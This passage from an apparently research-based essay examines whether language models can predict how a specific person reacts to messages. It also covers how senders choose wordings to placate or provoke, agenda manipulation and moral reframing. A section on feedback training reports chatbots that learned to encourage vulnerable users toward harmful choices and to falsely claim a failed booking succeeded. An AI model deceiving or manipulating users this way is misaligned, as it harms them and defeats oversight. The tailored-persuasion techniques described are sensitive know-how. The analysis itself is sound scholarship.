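GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate for conversations that it had personalised in pursuit of a harmful aim, with a correlation of 0.54. For personalised conversations with a benign aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that an overt strategy makes its effect easier to predict. But manipulative language is a poor guide to how much someone's view will change. When the researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to the size of the change, with a correlation of just 0.14.

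### Which message will work on this person

A sender who can't predict the size of a reaction could still choose well if the model ranked the messages in the right order. Of these results, the rank correlations in Pohl and colleagues' experiment come closest to testing this. They used Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that the person and the model put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ordering would score 0 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.020, which means it put about 51% of pairs in the same order as the person did.

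The participants disagreed about which comments were convincing, but the models ranked the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating. This suggests that the models applied a general idea of a good argument to everybody. The test is limited evidence about senders because a person may find a comment convincing without changing position, and because the profiles contained nothing the participants had written about the topic.

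Pohl and colleagues also varied the wording of the proposals. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of each proposal, such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", and half saw its negation. The researchers converted all the answers to the same scale. After participants read the comments, their support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points with the positive statement and 0.36 with the negative one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In simulations by Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05 points, respectively. A sender who relied on that model would have concluded that the wording strongly affected how people respond to arguments, when it made little or no difference.

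The wording did affect people's starting positions on shootouts and weight-loss drugs, where those who saw the positive statement reported more support. The experiment couldn't test whether the models would have predicted this, because the researchers gave the models each person's starting position.

Chen and colleagues' models had more information, since every post explained its author's view and the reasons for it, but they did only slightly better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best of the eight and was right about 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.178. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 0.079. Some of the apparent errors may not be real errors, because a reply that failed at first could have persuaded the author later in the discussion.

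The models' judgments matched those of the post authors in favouring longer replies and replies with links, but differed on finer points. Post authors were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. Confident language helped persuade people but had no clear effect on the models' judgments. The models also gave too much weight to credentials and personal experience, and apparently too little to emotion, although only about 1% of replies relied on emotion alone. The models' judgments matched each other considerably more than they matched the post authors', so a second model's agreement supports a forecast less than it seems to.

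In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) gave two older Llama models unfinished discussions from the same forum and asked how likely the author was to change their mind. Even after the researchers rescaled the forecasts using known outcomes, both models did slightly worse than a reference forecast. Adding labels for the rhetorical strategies in each reply, such as conceding a point, improved the predictions, so the text contained useful information that the models' forecasts did not capture.

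### What the model needs to know about the person

In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the most useful information for predicting a person's final position was their initial opinion. When the models had to guess it from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution of opinions wrong, and their predictions of people's final positions then differed systematically from the real ones. Removing demographics and personality scores from the profiles given to three of the models had no consistent effect. Those traits barely predicted how the human participants changed either, so including them could do little to improve a model's predictions.

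Shen and colleagues found much the same when they added demographics and personality scores to the conversations. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.384 to 0.424, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and the correlations for the other two models barely changed.

What people have said about the topic itself is more useful. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o predicted responses to new situations with these accuracies:

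| Information given to GPT-4o | Accuracy on new situations |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 39.3% |
| The same person's interview on a different topic | 44.6% |
| The same person's interview on the same topic | 63.1% |

Random guessing scored 43.1%, so an interview about a different topic barely helped. The models seem to have matched the new question to related remarks, without learning a way of reasoning about cameras that they could also apply to zoning.

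More material on the same topic didn't help much either. Once a model had five of a person's interview answers, adding the rest changed its average accuracy on new situations by no more than a point. In a further test about surveillance cameras, removing the first seven answers made its predictions much worse, but replacing the later ones with questions and answers about the weather did not. People tended to give their main reasons early. A short email in which the neighbour explains why he objects to losing parking spaces may be more useful than the rest of the secretary's folder.

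#### When past reactions are available

Forecasts work better when the model has seen how the person reacted to similar messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or intended to within a month. Each had rated ten messages on a five-point scale for content quality, help with cravings and help with quitting. The researchers gave a language model each person's profile and their ratings of seven messages, then asked it to predict their ratings of the other three.

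The best twins predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for content, 45% for cravings and 49% for quitting. Without the person's past ratings, no language model exceeded 39% and no conventional statistical model exceeded 38%. With the ratings grouped as negative, neutral or positive, the best twins were right 75% of the time for content, 66% for cravings and 70% for quitting. These grouped scores were easier to reach because most of the ratings were neutral or favourable.

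These are the most encouraging results for personalised prediction, but a sender in a dispute would rarely have the same advantages. The smokers wanted to quit and the messages offered help, so nobody was trying to overcome their opposition. The model also had seven reactions to messages of the same kind, on the same scale. The secretary may have ten years of the neighbour's complaints but no record of how he responded to different wordings of a proposal.

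Also, the smokers rated how helpful a message seemed, and the study didn't measure whether they smoked less afterwards. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may not fully capture a message's effect on behaviour. A neighbour could likewise call a notice fair and well written but still vote against the shed.

Part of the improvement may have come from learning how each person uses a rating scale. Some people rate nearly everything highly, which seven ratings are enough to reveal. A twin that had learned only this habit would predict the remaining ratings better than a model without it, but it couldn't identify which message suits the person best. None of the comparison models had the person's past ratings, so the study can't separate the effect of learning this habit from that of learning which messages the person prefers. In another test, messages that the twins rated highly also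 received higher average ratings from people than messages chosen at random. This shows that the twins can, to some extent, find messages that do well in general, but a sender could use such messages without a model of the target.

### How reliable the forecasts are now

An opinion model given only a person's demographics and personality is not reliable enough to choose between wordings for that person. Its forecasts are somewhat better when the person has explained their position on the same topic, and probably better still when there is a record of their reactions to similar messages. Even then, a confident forecast will often be wrong.

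These conclusions apply to the models that researchers tested, and developers have since released stronger ones. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, respectively. Shen and colleagues used considerably older models, including GPT-4o. Park and colleagues used the later Claude Opus 5.5, but to predict survey answers and choices in economic games rather than responses to persuasive messages.

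The evidence is mixed on whether better models will close the gap. GPT-5.5 did best in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and in additional tests Pohl and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally made smaller errors. But the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the six main models could rank the comments. Some of the difficulty probably lies in the profiles, as in the Twin-2K-500 studies, and a stronger model can't supply information they leave out.

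People's answers were fairly stable after two weeks, but that doesn't show that anyone could predict them from an interview, so the room for improvement is still unknown. A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would have a model use someone's own writings to choose among several wordings of one disputed proposal, randomly assign the wordings to comparable people, and measure whether those who saw the model's choice opposed the proposal less.

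## Choosing one wording from many

Suppose a sender has *n* wordings that describe the same plan and give the same facts. Let R(*x*) be the target's actual opposition after reading wording *x*, and P(*x*) the opposition that the opinion model predicts. The sender picks the wording with the lowest P(*x*) to placate the target and the one with the highest to provoke them. Software built to find the calmest description of a dispute will therefore find the most inflammatory one if somebody reverses the sign of P(*x*).

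In an invented case, Councillor Hart sits on a town's transport committee. A council officer wants to close Mill Street to cars on Saturdays for a six-month trial. The street's traders have asked for the trial, which would send traffic along Bridge Road. The officer drafts five emails that all contain these facts but open with different ones. An opinion model built from Hart's speeches and messages predicts how strongly she would oppose the plan after reading each email, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how strongly she would really oppose it, which the officer can't see.

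| The email opens with | Predicted opposition | Actual opposition |
|---|---|---|
| A. Closing the street to cars | 66 | 62 |
| B. Giving the street to pedestrians | 54 | 58 |
| C. The traders' request | 58 | 54 |
| D. The six-month limit | 60 | 60 |
| E. The diversion along Bridge Road | 62 | 66 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

To placate Hart, the officer sends B, expecting her opposition to be 6 points below average. It is only 2 points below, and C would have worked better. A colleague who wanted to provoke her would send A, expecting her opposition to be 6 points above average, but it would be only 2 points above. The model still helps both of them a little, since its predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with Hart's actual reactions.

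### How much the choice gains

A sender who picked a wording at random could expect the target's average opposition across the available wordings. The gain from using the model is how far the target's opposition to the chosen wording is from that average.

To calculate the expected gain, we assume that predicted and actual reactions to the wordings are jointly normal, with correlation *r*. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the actual reactions, which measures how much the wording matters to this person, and *t* the standard deviation of the predictions. Let *m*ₙ be the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

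The lowest of *n* predictions is on average *t* × *m*ₙ points below the mean prediction. When a prediction is *d* points below its mean, the actual reaction is on average *r* × (*s*/*t*) × *d* points below its own mean. Substituting *t* × *m*ₙ for *d* cancels *t*:

Expected gain = *r* × *s* × *m*ₙ

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the same formula gives the expected rise in opposition when the sender wants to provoke. If *s* is 4 points on a 100-point scale, the gains are as follows.

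| Number of wordings | *m*ₙ | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Going from 10 wordings to 100 raises the gain by about 63%, while tripling the correlation triples it. A chatbot can write 100 wordings in minutes, so the accuracy of the forecast usually limits the gain. If the person hardly cares about wording, *s* is close to zero and even a perfect forecast produces almost no gain.

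The formula also treats the wordings as independent draws, but ten paraphrases that Hart would read in the same way should count as one. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that selects persuasive sentences from a set of candidates, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps the most persuasive in each group. A sender who did this would have fewer wordings but a more realistic *n*. A fixed set of facts probably allows only a limited number of distinct presentations, so the figures for 100 wordings are optimistic.

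### Why the forecast gain is too large

Suppose the model is uncalibrated, so its predictions vary as much as the real reactions despite being only partly accurate. With ten wordings and *s* = 4, the lowest prediction will average about 6.2 points (4 × 1.54) below the mean. The sender will expect a gain of 6.2 points but on average get 1.2 if *r* is 0.2, or 3.7 if *r* is 0.6.

A wording can have the lowest predicted opposition because it really is good or because the model has underestimated the opposition to it. Picking the lowest prediction favours both kinds of wording, so the chosen one tends to do worse than predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. It arises even when each estimate is correct on average. If three wordings have exactly the same effect and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking wording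 will on average seem 0.85 points better than it is.

Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they called "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case, this multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by *r* × (*s*/*t*). Hart's predicted and real reactions vary equally, so the multiplier equals *r*, which is 0.6. The adjustment moves the forecast for email B from 54 to 56.4 and reduces the expected gain from 6 points to 3.6.

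The officer would still choose B, because the adjustment leaves the five emails in the same order. But an officer who expects 3.6 points may decide that changing the plan would do more good than rewording it. The adjustment can change the order when some predictions are less reliable than others, because it pulls those further towards the mean.

The sender has to know *r* to make the adjustment, and finding *r* requires a record of the person's reactions to earlier wordings and the model's predictions of those reactions. Few senders have such a record for a single person.

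### Which correlation belongs in the formula

The *r* in the formula is a correlation across different wordings for one person. Most published correlations are across different people, and using one of those in the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

A model could know exactly how strongly each of 1,000 residents opposes the closure before they read anything, yet predict that wording makes no difference. If the residents' initial opposition has a standard deviation of 20 points and the wording moves it with a standard deviation of 4, the model's predictions would correlate at 0.98 with actual opposition across all residents and wordings. Putting 0.98 into the formula for ten wordings gives a gain of about 6 points, but the real gain is zero because the model's forecast for each resident is the same for every wording.

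The correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for their full digital twins compares people, so it is not the *r* of 0.2 in the gain table. The correlations that Shen and colleagues reported also compare people. Han and colleagues pooled their results over many smokers, so they don't provide an *r* for any one smoker either.

Pohl and colleagues had each participant and the matching model rank the same three comments, which is the right kind of comparison. Their best rank correlation was 0.02, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.03 under the normal assumption. With ten wordings and *s* = 4, the gain would be 0.2 points. Participants ranked arguments by how convincing they were, so this result is only a rough guide to rewording a proposal. Still, it suggests that even an *r* of 0.2 would be an achievement for a model built from demographics and personality scores.

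The model also has to predict the outcome the sender wants, which ratings of a message may not reflect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapts its persuasion to people's physiological signals, cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

### When a small error changes the decision

A two-point gain may make no difference or may change the person's decision, depending on how close they are to changing their mind. Suppose Hart votes against the closure whenever her opposition is above 57. The model predicts 54 for email B, so the officer expects her support. Her actual opposition is 58, four points higher than predicted, and she votes no. Email C would have won her vote.

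Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, prove that such jumps are common in a more general model. They start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic model in which a sender knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender commits to a rule for what to signal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs by the laws of probability, and takes the action that seems best for them.

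Dütting and colleagues add an earlier step, in which the framing sets the receiver's starting belief. A "belief oracle", in practice a language model, estimates the starting belief that each framing would produce. Unlike in Chong and Druckman's formula, framing here changes what the receiver thinks is true but not their preferences.

Their example has a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. The judge starts with a 0.33 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps "guilty" and "innocent" in this rule, but its figures require this version.) After a recommendation to convict, the probability of guilt is

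0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.496

This is just under one-half, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's language raises the starting belief from 0.33 to one-third, the result is exactly one-half. The model assumes that the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor, so the judge follows every recommendation to convict, and the conviction rate rises from zero to about two-thirds. An oracle that was wrong by a third of a percentage point could therefore lose the prosecutor every conviction.

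Dütting and colleagues prove that when the rule is fixed, the sender's payoff almost always has jumps like this, unless every signal rules out at least one possibility. They also prove that finding the best framing under a fixed rule is NP-hard, even with a perfect oracle and a sender who can produce any belief. This means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The result concerns searching through everything the sender might say when there are many possible states of the world, so it doesn't protect Hart from an officer who can check each of five emails.

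The problem becomes easier if the sender can choose the rule along with the framing. The sender's best payoff then changes smoothly with the receiver's starting belief, so a small error in the oracle lowers the payoff only slightly. The prosecutor, for example, could recommend conviction for 49% of innocent defendants instead of 50%. With a starting belief of 0.33, the probability of guilt after a recommendation would be just above one-half, and the conviction rate would still be about 66%. But changing the rule affects what the receiver learns as well as the wording. For the council officer, the equivalent would be deciding which traffic figures Hart sees.

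#### The experiments

Dütting and colleagues tested the combined approach with GPT-4o-mini. The model wrote a framing, scored how well the facts supported it, and estimated what the receiver would believe after reading it. Conventional software calculated the best rule for that belief and the sender's payoff. GPT-4o-mini then revised the framing in response to the score, and the cycle repeated.

In the main case, an estate agent named Jeremy introduces himself to two invented buyers. Henry is single, loves the outdoors and wants a house that needs little upkeep. Lilly wants a spacious suburban home for her children and dog. Each buyer forms a belief about whether Jeremy's houses are likely to be good or bad, and cheap or expensive. The table shows Jeremy's payoff, calculated from the model's estimates of those beliefs.

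| Description of Jeremy | Payoff with Henry | Payoff with Lilly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| His original profile | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| The best description found | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Upper limit, if any belief were possible | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The description for Henry mentions Jeremy's hiking and leaves out his work for a homeowners' association, whose rules Henry might dislike. The one for Lilly mentions Jeremy's dog. These changes of emphasis fit the facts in the profile, but the system also told Henry that Jeremy was "specializing in finding the perfect homes for outdoor enthusiasts like you", which nothing in the profile supports. Some of the gain may therefore have come from unsupported claims, despite the score for factual support.

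The researchers then asked 50 Americans what each buyer would believe after reading a description. The participants' average answers moved in the same direction as the model's but by less, and varied more. The optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern, since the system picked the description that scored best by its own estimates. The model may also exaggerate the effects of descriptions in general. The participants were guessing what an invented buyer would think, so the experiment didn't test whether a tailored description changes its target's own beliefs. In a second case, the system rewrote an outdoor clothing advertisement for fashion-conscious shoppers and cut most of the technical detail. The researchers measured the new version's success only with the model's estimates.

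### Choosing the question and the order

A sender who can't reduce Hart's opposition may be able to change what she votes on. Suppose her committee has three members, and each ranks three options.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | No closure | Permanent closure | Saturday closure |
| Lind | Saturday closure | No closure | Permanent closure |
| Okoro | Permanent closure | Saturday closure | No closure |

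Hart ranks the Saturday closure last because she thinks a part-time closure would confuse drivers. If all three vote for what they prefer, no closure beats permanent closure, permanent closure beats Saturday closure, and Saturday closure beats no closure, each by two votes to one. The officer can therefore get the Saturday closure by first asking the committee to choose between permanent closure and none. No closure wins that vote but loses the final one to the Saturday closure, so Hart gets the option she likes least without anyone having tried to change her mind.

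Plott and Levine (1978) studied this kind of power in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, after a vote in their own flying club. The club had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. An earlier working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), reports that they applied their theory to a real decision and ran several series of experiments. They concluded that the way an agenda groups the options has a large influence on what a committee chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. The 1978 article says that controlling the agenda alone can be enough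 to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", though Plott and Levine did not yet know the limits of that range.

Voters can limit the agenda setter's power by looking ahead. If Hart realises that a first-round win for no closure will lead to the Saturday closure, she can join Okoro in voting for permanent closure. Permanent closure then beats the Saturday closure, so she gets her second choice instead of her third. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theorists held that such strategic voting greatly reduces the agenda setter's power. The article finds that the setter keeps more influence than that when all the kinds of agenda allowed by ordinary parliamentary practice are considered.

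Members may also do little to punish a chair who abuses the position. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which chairs arranged a series of yes-or-no votes to suit themselves. Other members punished them only weakly because the chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic", from the Greek for choosing, for the art of arranging other people's alternatives to one's own advantage. *The Art of Political Manipulation* (Riker, 1986) tells twelve stories of political strategy, including one about Abraham Lincoln's 1858 debates with Stephen Douglas, his rival for an Illinois Senate seat. Lincoln asked Douglas whether settlers could keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Answering "no" would hurt Douglas in Illinois,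 and answering "yes" would hurt him in the South, where he would need support to become president. Lincoln could therefore gain from the question without knowing which answer Douglas would give.

An opinion model may be more useful for arranging a council's votes than for choosing words. The officer arranging them needs to know how each councillor ranks the options, and models predict people's existing views better than they predict reactions to messages. The officer also needs control of the agenda, which most senders don't have.

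### Learning the choice from feedback

A system can also learn which wording to use from people's reactions, without an explicit model of their opinions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, hold many conversations with these users, collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained the model towards replies that earned approval. They then repeated the process with the retrained model.

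In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but some, whom the researchers called "gameable", approved of being encouraged to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others sound advice. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible, but the researchers found the same effect without telling the chatbot this. The chatbot had learned to recognise a type of person and choose its words accordingly, which is a crude substitute for a model of each user's opinions.

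Filtering the training data sometimes made the behaviour subtler. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

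These results show what such training can produce, but no real person took part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later used feedback from real people. Participants in the UK discussed political issues with chatbots and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In later experiments, a chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

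This selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points for chatbots built on Meta's openly available Llama models, but by only 0.63 points on average for OpenAI and xAI models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI and xAI models may produce more consistent replies, leaving less to choose between. That would mean a smaller *s* in the gain formula. The researchers also expect selection would work better if the system could choose among replies that use different persuasive strategies, since each conversation in their experiments used only one.

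The gains can't be converted into a value of *r* for rewording, partly because the system chose again at every turn and the replies differed in content as well as wording. With the Llama models, selection added about one checkable factual claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. An officer using such a system to write to Hart would have to check every draft against the plan, because the draft with the best predicted effect might contain a false traffic figure.

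## Wording that lowers a person's opposition

Suppose Councillor Hart's main objection to closing Mill Street is that the cars will use Bridge Road instead. In her speeches she has long defended independent shops, praised last year's closure for the Christmas market, and attacked "low-traffic neighbourhoods" as the other party's idea. An officer who knows this can try to lower her opposition in several ways without changing the plan.

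| What the wording does | What the officer might write |
|---|---|
| Appeals to her own values | "Independent shopkeepers asked for this trial." |
| Links the plan to something she already believes | "It would work like the Christmas market closure, which you praised." |
| Drops terms that signal the other side | "Saturday closure" instead of "low-traffic neighbourhood" |
| Stresses a shared goal | "We both want a busy town centre." |
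| Leaves the contested point vague | "The council will manage traffic during the trial." |

Hart can't learn how busy Bridge Road will be from any of these lines. The vague one makes her less likely to notice the problem, and the others can have the same effect in an email that leaves out the diversion.

### Resolving a disagreement and concealing it

A wording addresses an objection if it gives the person relevant information or reasons. If Hart fears that traffic on Bridge Road will rise by 30% and the officer's survey predicts 5%, an email that reports the survey may lower her opposition for a good reason. The officer could also promise to end the trial if traffic rises by more than 10%, but that would change the plan as well as the wording.

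The email resolves the disagreement if Hart knows what will happen on Bridge Road and no longer objects to it, but conceals the disagreement if she objects less only because she doesn't realize what will happen there. She might also know about the traffic and still dislike it, but decide that helping the shops matters more. In Chong and Druckman's formula, her rating of the plan on traffic would stay negative, but another consideration would outweigh it. The line about shopkeepers can honestly persuade her of this if the email states the diversion plainly.

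Finding out which has happened requires giving Hart the missing fact and seeing whether her opposition returns. Her first reaction to the email can look the same in every case, so a model that predicts only this reaction gives the sender no reason to answer her objection rather than leave the fact out. The model may even predict a better reaction to the omission, because an email that reports a 5% increase reminds Hart of a problem that a vaguer one lets her forget.

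### Appealing to values the person already holds

In moral reframing, someone argues for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. Much of the early evidence comes from Feinberg, of the University of Toronto, and Willer, of Stanford University. They drew on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, American liberals put more weight on harm and fairness than conservatives do, and less on loyalty, authority and purity.

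In an experiment published in 2015, researchers recruited 261 people from a pool of university alumni to read a short article. Some read a defence of same-sex marriage based on fairness, which argued that all citizens deserve equal treatment. Others read a defence based on loyalty, which described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. A third group read about the history of skiing. Everyone then rated their agreement with six statements about same-sex marriage on a scale from 1 to 5.

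| Difference in support for same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty article compared with skiing | +0.52 | −0.21 |
| Fairness article compared with skiing | −0.07 | +0.23 |
| Loyalty article compared with fairness | +0.58 | −0.44 |

The loyalty article raised conservatives' support by about an eighth of the scale's range compared with the skiing article. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 1.02 points, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large. The fairness article made almost no difference to conservatives' support. This suggests that the appeal to loyalty caused the increase, and that merely dropping the other side's moral language would have had little effect.

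Liberals supported same-sex marriage less after the loyalty article than after the fairness article, though neither group differed statistically significantly from the skiing group. A message that lowers an opponent's opposition can therefore also lower an ally's support, which gives the sender a reason to keep the message private.

The figures for conservatives are estimates for a person one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant. The average was 3.49 on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate, so this person would score 4.94, which is only mildly conservative. A committed opponent might react differently.

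The technique also worked on liberals, whose support for high military spending was 0.52 points higher after an article on how the military helps disadvantaged people than after one on national unity and greatness. Another experiment measured each participant's values. Compared with an article about neckties, an argument that making English the official language of the United States would be fairer to immigrants raised support for the policy by 0.48 points among people who valued fairness unusually highly. It had no significant effect on people who put less weight on fairness. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using an opinion model, since it relied on what people said about their values. But everyone in a group read the same article, so it didn't test choosing an argument for one person.

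People rarely appeal to their opponents' values unaided. When the researchers asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, 9% appealed to distinctively conservative values and 34% contradicted them. Only 8% of 84 conservatives appealed to liberal values when arguing for official English. Yet when the researchers showed other participants two articles, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the one that appealed to the other side's values as more persuasive to that side. A language model could help by drafting arguments that people would recognise as effective but not think of themselves.

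#### Later evidence and limits

Feinberg and Willer later reviewed a decade of research and reported that moral reframing had worked on topics including economic inequality and environmental protection. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* tested whether the technique could make people less attached to their own party's candidate in the 2016 US presidential election.

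Day, Fiske and colleagues found the effect inconsistently in 2014, and only among conservatives. Their messages were one sentence long, which may explain the weaker results. If so, an officer who changes one line of an email should expect a smaller effect than the 2015 articles had, since those were about 300 words long and each made a different argument.

Why reframing works is also in dispute. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, describes objections to both the evidence that moral psychology differs between cultures and the theoretical case for reframing. It adds that if these objections are right, it is a puzzle why reframing seems to work. A profile of someone's moral foundations may therefore be a poor guide to which argument will persuade them, even if reframed arguments do well on average.

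*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) looked beyond politics to ordinary online discussions on a broad range of topics. It found that persuasion was associated with the participants expressing similar values. That fits moral reframing, but people who share values may also persuade each other more easily for other reasons, such as already agreeing on most of the facts.

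### Using the person's traits and opinions

Before language models could write fluent messages, Ding and Pan (2016), in *Personalized Emphasis Framing for Persuasive Message Generation*, tested whether people could tailor an advertisement to a recipient's personality and values. They gave online workers a car's specifications and the recipient's most prominent personality trait and value, and the workers chose one feature to emphasise, such as safety or style, and wrote a message. The workers then did the same for a recipient with the opposite profile.

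The researchers showed 145 new people a message written for someone like them and one written for their opposite. Seventy-seven preferred the matching message and 68 preferred the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Ding and Pan then built a statistical model from the traits of 594 people and their rankings of eight car features. The model also considered the car's strengths. In a test on 38 people, its first choice of feature to emphasise matched theirs 62% of the time, compared with 54% for a rule based only on those strengths. The test measured agreement about what to emphasise, so it doesn't show that the model's messages would sell more cars.

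A sender can also tailor a message to a person's stated opinion, which is more specific than a personality trait. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAILOR-CGO, a dataset of 22,400 replies to worries about vaccines. Six language models wrote the replies, and each reply had to use an opinion that the reader supposedly held. In one example, the reader worries that a vaccine can cause a fever and believes that the military acts in the public's best interest. The reply compares vaccination to a military training exercise and describes the fever as a sign that the training is working.

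This reply addresses the worry by explaining why the fever occurs. Under the rules, a good reply had to answer the concern fully, be weaker without the opinion, and accept the opinion as true. A sender who follows that last rule may persuade someone on one subject by endorsing a mistake about another.

GPT-4-Turbo gave the lowest scores to replies that sought common ground in opinions on the divisive subjects of discrimination, race, or gender and sexuality. It gave the highest scores to replies that used opinions about self-perception and leadership. There were exceptions, such as opinions about religion, which scored poorly overall but were useful for answering the worry that a vaccine could transmit the disease itself.

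Three public health experts also compared 60 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was the best of 20 according to an automatic scorer, and the other was a random choice. The experts showed no statistically significant preference for the selected replies, but they thought 87.5% of the replies would be useful to someone who advises people about vaccines.

Stureborg and colleagues measured how well replies were tailored to a reader's worry and opinion, but did not test whether they persuaded such a reader. They adapted the opinions from survey questions, so the replies were not aimed at real people. They also thought many of the replies seemed artificial and unpersuasive.

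*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used real people's stated views. Participants rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot for about five minutes. The researchers gave the chatbot each person's rating and told it to raise low ratings and lower high ones without stating that aim. The paper's title reports lasting changes, which makes the study important evidence about hidden persuasion. It is weaker evidence about opinion models, because the chatbot started with only one number about each person and used it mainly to decide whether to raise or lower the rating.

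### The Habermas Machine

The same machinery can also help people find wording that a whole group accepts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five people, in these steps:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
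2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, called the personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election that gives every participant equal weight. It repeats the process to produce four winning candidates.
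5. The participants rank these candidates themselves, and the same voting method picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

The reward model in step 3 is a narrow opinion model. The system uses its predictions to reduce opposition across the group, and every participant can criticise the result. Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

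#### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one, 75 participants were trained as mediators and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred to the machine's. The groups still chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison did not include a round of criticism. In other experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one 64% to 68% of the time.

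The discussions also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Participants said their view had not changed in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

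Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that people didn't agree with them because they were vague. The statements also reflected dissenters' opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the text.

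The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose again, and opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions but did not move on Brexit.

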